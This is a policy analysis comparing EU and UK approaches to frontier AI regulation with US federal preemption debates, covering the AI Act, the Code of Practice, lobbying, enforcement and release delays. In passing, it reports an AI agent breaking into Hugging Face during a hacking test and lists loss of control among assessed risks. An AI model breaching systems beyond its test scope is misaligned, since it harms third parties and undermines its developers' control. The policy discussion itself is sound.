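After California enacted SB 53, developers had duties they wanted to keep uniform, and members of Congress had a text to borrow from. The House draft of June 2026 could therefore propose moving those duties into federal law instead of abolishing them. Supporters of preemption also began to offer more in exchange for it. In 2025 they sought ten years without state regulation and offered nothing in return. A year later, the House draft offered audits and daily fines in exchange for three years without state rules on development.

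Whether AI needs its own regulation is still in dispute, because asking for federal regulation can be a way of asking for none. One way to tell whether a group wants regulation is to look at what it wants states to do until Congress acts. TechNet wants them to hold off on frontier laws, so a deadlock in Congress would leave only general law and the frontier laws that states had already passed. OpenAI wants them to keep legislating, so a deadlock would produce more laws like those in California and Illinois. Both say they want a national standard, but only OpenAI's position keeps up the pressure on Congress to write one.

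Floor preemption would let both the federal government and the states regulate, so the patchwork CCIA complains about would remain, though frontier developers would face only a few similar laws. Developers usually release a model nationwide at once, so whichever state is strictest on each duty could in effect set the national rule. A federal ceiling would prevent this, but the Democratic House that takes office in January seems unlikely to pass one.

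## What the European Union and the United Kingdom show

The European Union (EU) and the United Kingdom took opposite approaches to regulating AI while Congress was still debating a first law on frontier AI. The EU passed a general statute on AI in 2024. The United Kingdom left AI to its existing regulators and promised a law on the most powerful models, but has not yet introduced one.

### The European duties on general-purpose models

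Most of the EU AI Act regulates how AI is used. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending. A separate chapter on general-purpose models puts duties on the developer, which the Act calls the provider, regardless of what customers do with the model.

Every provider must keep technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source license is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

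The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and can argue that its model is an exception. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The risks include loss of human control, harmful manipulation, cybersecurity and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Because the threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, the Act probably covers many of the Claude models that SB 53 does not cover.

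### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Act states these duties in general terms, so a developer can't tell from the text how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice supplies the detail. *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI Code delayed until August*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the code as voluntary and written by independent experts with help from interested groups. The experts missed their deadline of 2 May 2025 and finished on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk.

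Following the Code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act, but isn't proof of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models, mainly checks whether a signatory has done what the Code describes. A company that hasn't signed has to show that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the Code when setting fines.

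Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. Google signed despite worrying that parts of the Code departed from EU copyright law, slowed approvals or exposed trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". None of the leading Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories.

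Most of these objections were about copyright and legal scope, and even xAI signed the safety chapter. This fits CSIS's finding that frontier rules tend to copy what developers already do. Refusing to sign also gains a company less than it may seem to, since Meta must still meet every duty in the Act itself.

### What industry asked for in Brussels

The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. When legislators began to add some, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI argued that the main duties should fall on companies that put a model to a high-risk use. OpenAI told officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In June 2023, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Airbus and Renault signed a letter warning that the draft would damage Europe's competitiveness.

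The strongest push came from France, Germany and Italy, which proposed in November 2023 that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had lobbied for lighter rules. The next month, legislators reached a deal that kept binding duties on models but reserved the heavier ones for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, gave open-source developers their exemption and left much of the detail to a code. The French and German governments had their own reasons to protect a national AI company, so they may have favored lighter rules before the companies lobbied them.

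Developers also had their own workshops while the experts drafted the Code. Between the first and final drafts, large-scale discrimination dropped off the list of risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess. The four that remain are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Industry groups complained that requiring outside evaluation went beyond the Act. The final Code still requires it, except when a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Legislators in California and New York removed their versions of this requirement.

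In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the high-risk rules and the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission said there would be no pause, but four months later it proposed pausing the high-risk rules as part of a package of simplifications known as the AI Omnibus, which is now law.

| Provision | Original date | Date now |
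|---|---|---|
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale; otherwise unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
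| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The companies got a 16-month delay for one set of high-risk rules, a 12-month delay for the other, and none for general-purpose models. Lobbying only partly explains the delays. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and many governments were late too. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their single contact point for market supervision, although the deadline was August 2025. Williams (2025) reports in *EU delays AI Act, sparking uncertainty & compliance concerns* that some business leaders were already criticizing the uncertainty the delays created.

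Similarly, Colorado replaced its broad law on high-risk uses before the duties began, while other states' narrower frontier laws survived. Rules on uses cost thousands of ordinary businesses money, and those businesses can complain to local politicians, whereas rules on frontier models bind a few companies, most of which are foreign in Europe's case.

### Britain's sector regulators

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace the British approach to a preference for narrow rules that lasted through several governments. In 2018 a House of Lords committee found existing regulation sufficient and called the real risks of AI "far more mundane" than superintelligence. A government paper of July 2022 proposed regulating the use of AI rather than the technology itself. Existing regulators would apply a common set of principles with a light touch, preferring guidance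 to new duties. The financial regulator would oversee a bank's use of AI, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee a broadcaster's.

The UK government's 2021 strategy listed contradictory approaches and overlapping mandates as drawbacks of regulating AI sector by sector. It devoted little space to models that don't belong to any one sector, which became the larger problem after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Britain responded by founding the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI) in 2023 to test frontier models, but it didn't require developers to submit them.

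Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's program, repeated the commitment in softer words, but no bill on frontier AI has followed.

To fill the gap, Ritchie and colleagues propose keeping rules for how AI is used, updating the law on copyright, discrimination and AI agents, and adding a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. Under principles-based regulation, the law sets broad obligations and the regulator judges whether each company's methods meet them. Britain's financial regulator combines broad obligations, such as acting with due skill, care and diligence, with detailed rules.

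This separate layer would cover conduct that sector regulators have no obvious reason to examine, such as how an American laboratory isolates an agent during a hacking test. Broad principles would also last longer than a compute threshold. But developers couldn't be sure in advance what would satisfy the regulator, which is one of TechNet's complaints about general law. The proposal therefore depends on a regulator with enough technical skill to give sensible answers, and AISI gives Britain a head start.

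### The bill that ministers no longer want

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued in the autumn of 2026 that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence. Narayan said the country lacks the power and data centers to build one, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that the copyright claim overstated English law. Training on unlicensed material may infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a lawsuit by the owner, not a criminal charge. The copyright argument also has little to do with safety, since British copyright law doesn't stop a company from training a model in California and selling it in London. Getty Images dropped its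 claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

Days later Narayan sounded readier to legislate. In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." A written statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), said the government was considering how to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against AI risks, including loss of control. The bill protects services such as energy, health and drinking water. One option was having organizations report near misses.

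The UK government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its aim as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the amendment far more broadly. In Smith's reading, if an energy company or data center relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever that developer was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions. Smith objects that ministers introduced such a power at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left little time for scrutiny.

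If Smith is right about the cyber law's reach, Britain may use it to regulate some frontier developers while saying it doesn't want a frontier law. This power would be limited because it would depend on an essential service using the model. An agent that broke into a company like Hugging Face during a test might still fall outside it. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

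A committee of MPs wants much more regulation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law on frontier AI. These include no legal right to examine a model, no duty to report incidents, no control over training and internal use, and no power to stop a release. The committee praises AISI but points out that it isn't a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation.

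On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposes making independent testing before release a legal duty, because Britain might lose access to frontier models. In *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026), Reynolds added that passing a law would not simply make the risks "go away".

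Both the public's access to AI models and AISI's early access to them are at stake. A developer that makes $100 million a year in profit from British customers would lose money by leaving Britain to avoid $20 million in compliance costs, but it might release a model elsewhere first and let British users wait for the tests. AISI's early access is voluntary, and a company can withdraw it at any time. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear a new regulator would endanger this access. Losing it is the more serious worry, because Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain but would struggle to make an American company share a model it had not yet decided to sell there. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replies that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

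### Enforcement and published documents

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, restrict the model's sale and order a company to fix a problem. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

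So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then and that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

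The EU has legal power but only a small team of testers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical specialists but cannot compel anyone to cooperate. It has still achieved a good deal by asking. It was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and it found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours.

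The Hugging Face break-in happened three weeks before the Commission's new powers began, but the developer's duties had applied for almost a year. Brando Benifei, who had led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Act may not have required OpenAI to do more, because it exempts research and testing on a model before the model goes on the market. OpenAI's duties could therefore depend on whether it was already selling the models it tested. The Code goes further, asking signatories to manage severe risks throughout development and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Meta's complaint that the Code exceeds the Act looks accurate here, but the extra requirements would have been useful.

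In January 2026 the EU and the UK both had to deal with sexualized images of real people that users had made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Both first used their laws on online platforms. Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, and two weeks later the Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act. General law was quicker to use in both places, even though the EU already had an AI statute. Both have since also acted directly against the practice. Groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce, which want new AI rules only where existing law leaves gaps, recommend roughly this order.

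Published safety documents are poor evidence of what the AI Act has achieved. Developers promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and Meta published one in February 2025, five months before it refused to sign the Code. SB 53 now also requires developers to publish them. Under the Code, signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where these would help manage the risks. The summary of training content is more clearly a result of the Act, but it bears more on copyright and privacy than on catastrophes.

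### Delayed releases

The best evidence on the burden of regulation is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. It compares EU and UK release dates with American ones for 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
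| The same for Meta alone | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay in getting the top-ranked model | 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |

The 71-day delay also overstates what European businesses lost, because software developers could use Claude 3 Opus from the same day as Americans.

The dataset contains 68 cases of delay or non-release across the two markets. Regulation was probably the main cause of 56 of them, mostly data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. Smith cites the 7% figure as a warning against regulating AI through the cyber bill. The figure is a fair warning that regulation can delay models, but the law mainly responsible is a general law that predates ChatGPT.

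British and EU data protection laws are broadly similar because Britain kept the EU's rules when it left. The researchers attribute the gap between 11% and 7% mainly to EU regulators enforcing the rules more strictly and taking longer to explain how they apply to language models. How regulators enforce and explain a law can therefore matter as much as whether the law mentions AI.

Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, with the Act's duties on models already in force, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any public release in either market. This is weak evidence against Reynolds' fear, because nobody could yet fine the companies for breaking those duties. The larger interruption of 2026 came when US export controls made Anthropic withdraw Fable, which would have happened with or without a British or European law.

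### One set of suppliers

Britain's experience doesn't clearly show what happens without frontier AI law, because its residents mostly use models from American companies that also sell in the EU and California. A developer that tests a model to satisfy the EU's AI Office will usually sell the same model in Britain, so British users get some of the benefit of the EU's law even though their own government declined to pass one like it. If the EU and the American states repealed their laws, Britain's record might look worse even if British policy stayed the same.

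The same problem makes it hard to credit the EU with safer models. The AI Office has had its powers for only four months, and older models don't have to comply until August 2027. The study of delays can't include products that companies never built, or models they changed before release to avoid trouble with regulators.

Uses of AI may allow a better comparison than frontier models do. From December 2027, an employer in Dublin that uses software to choose between job applicants will have to follow the EU's high-risk rules, while one in Belfast will be under general British law unless Parliament changes it. Researchers could compare how quickly employers in each city adopt the software and how fairly they treat applicants, as long as vendors don't sell the European version in both.
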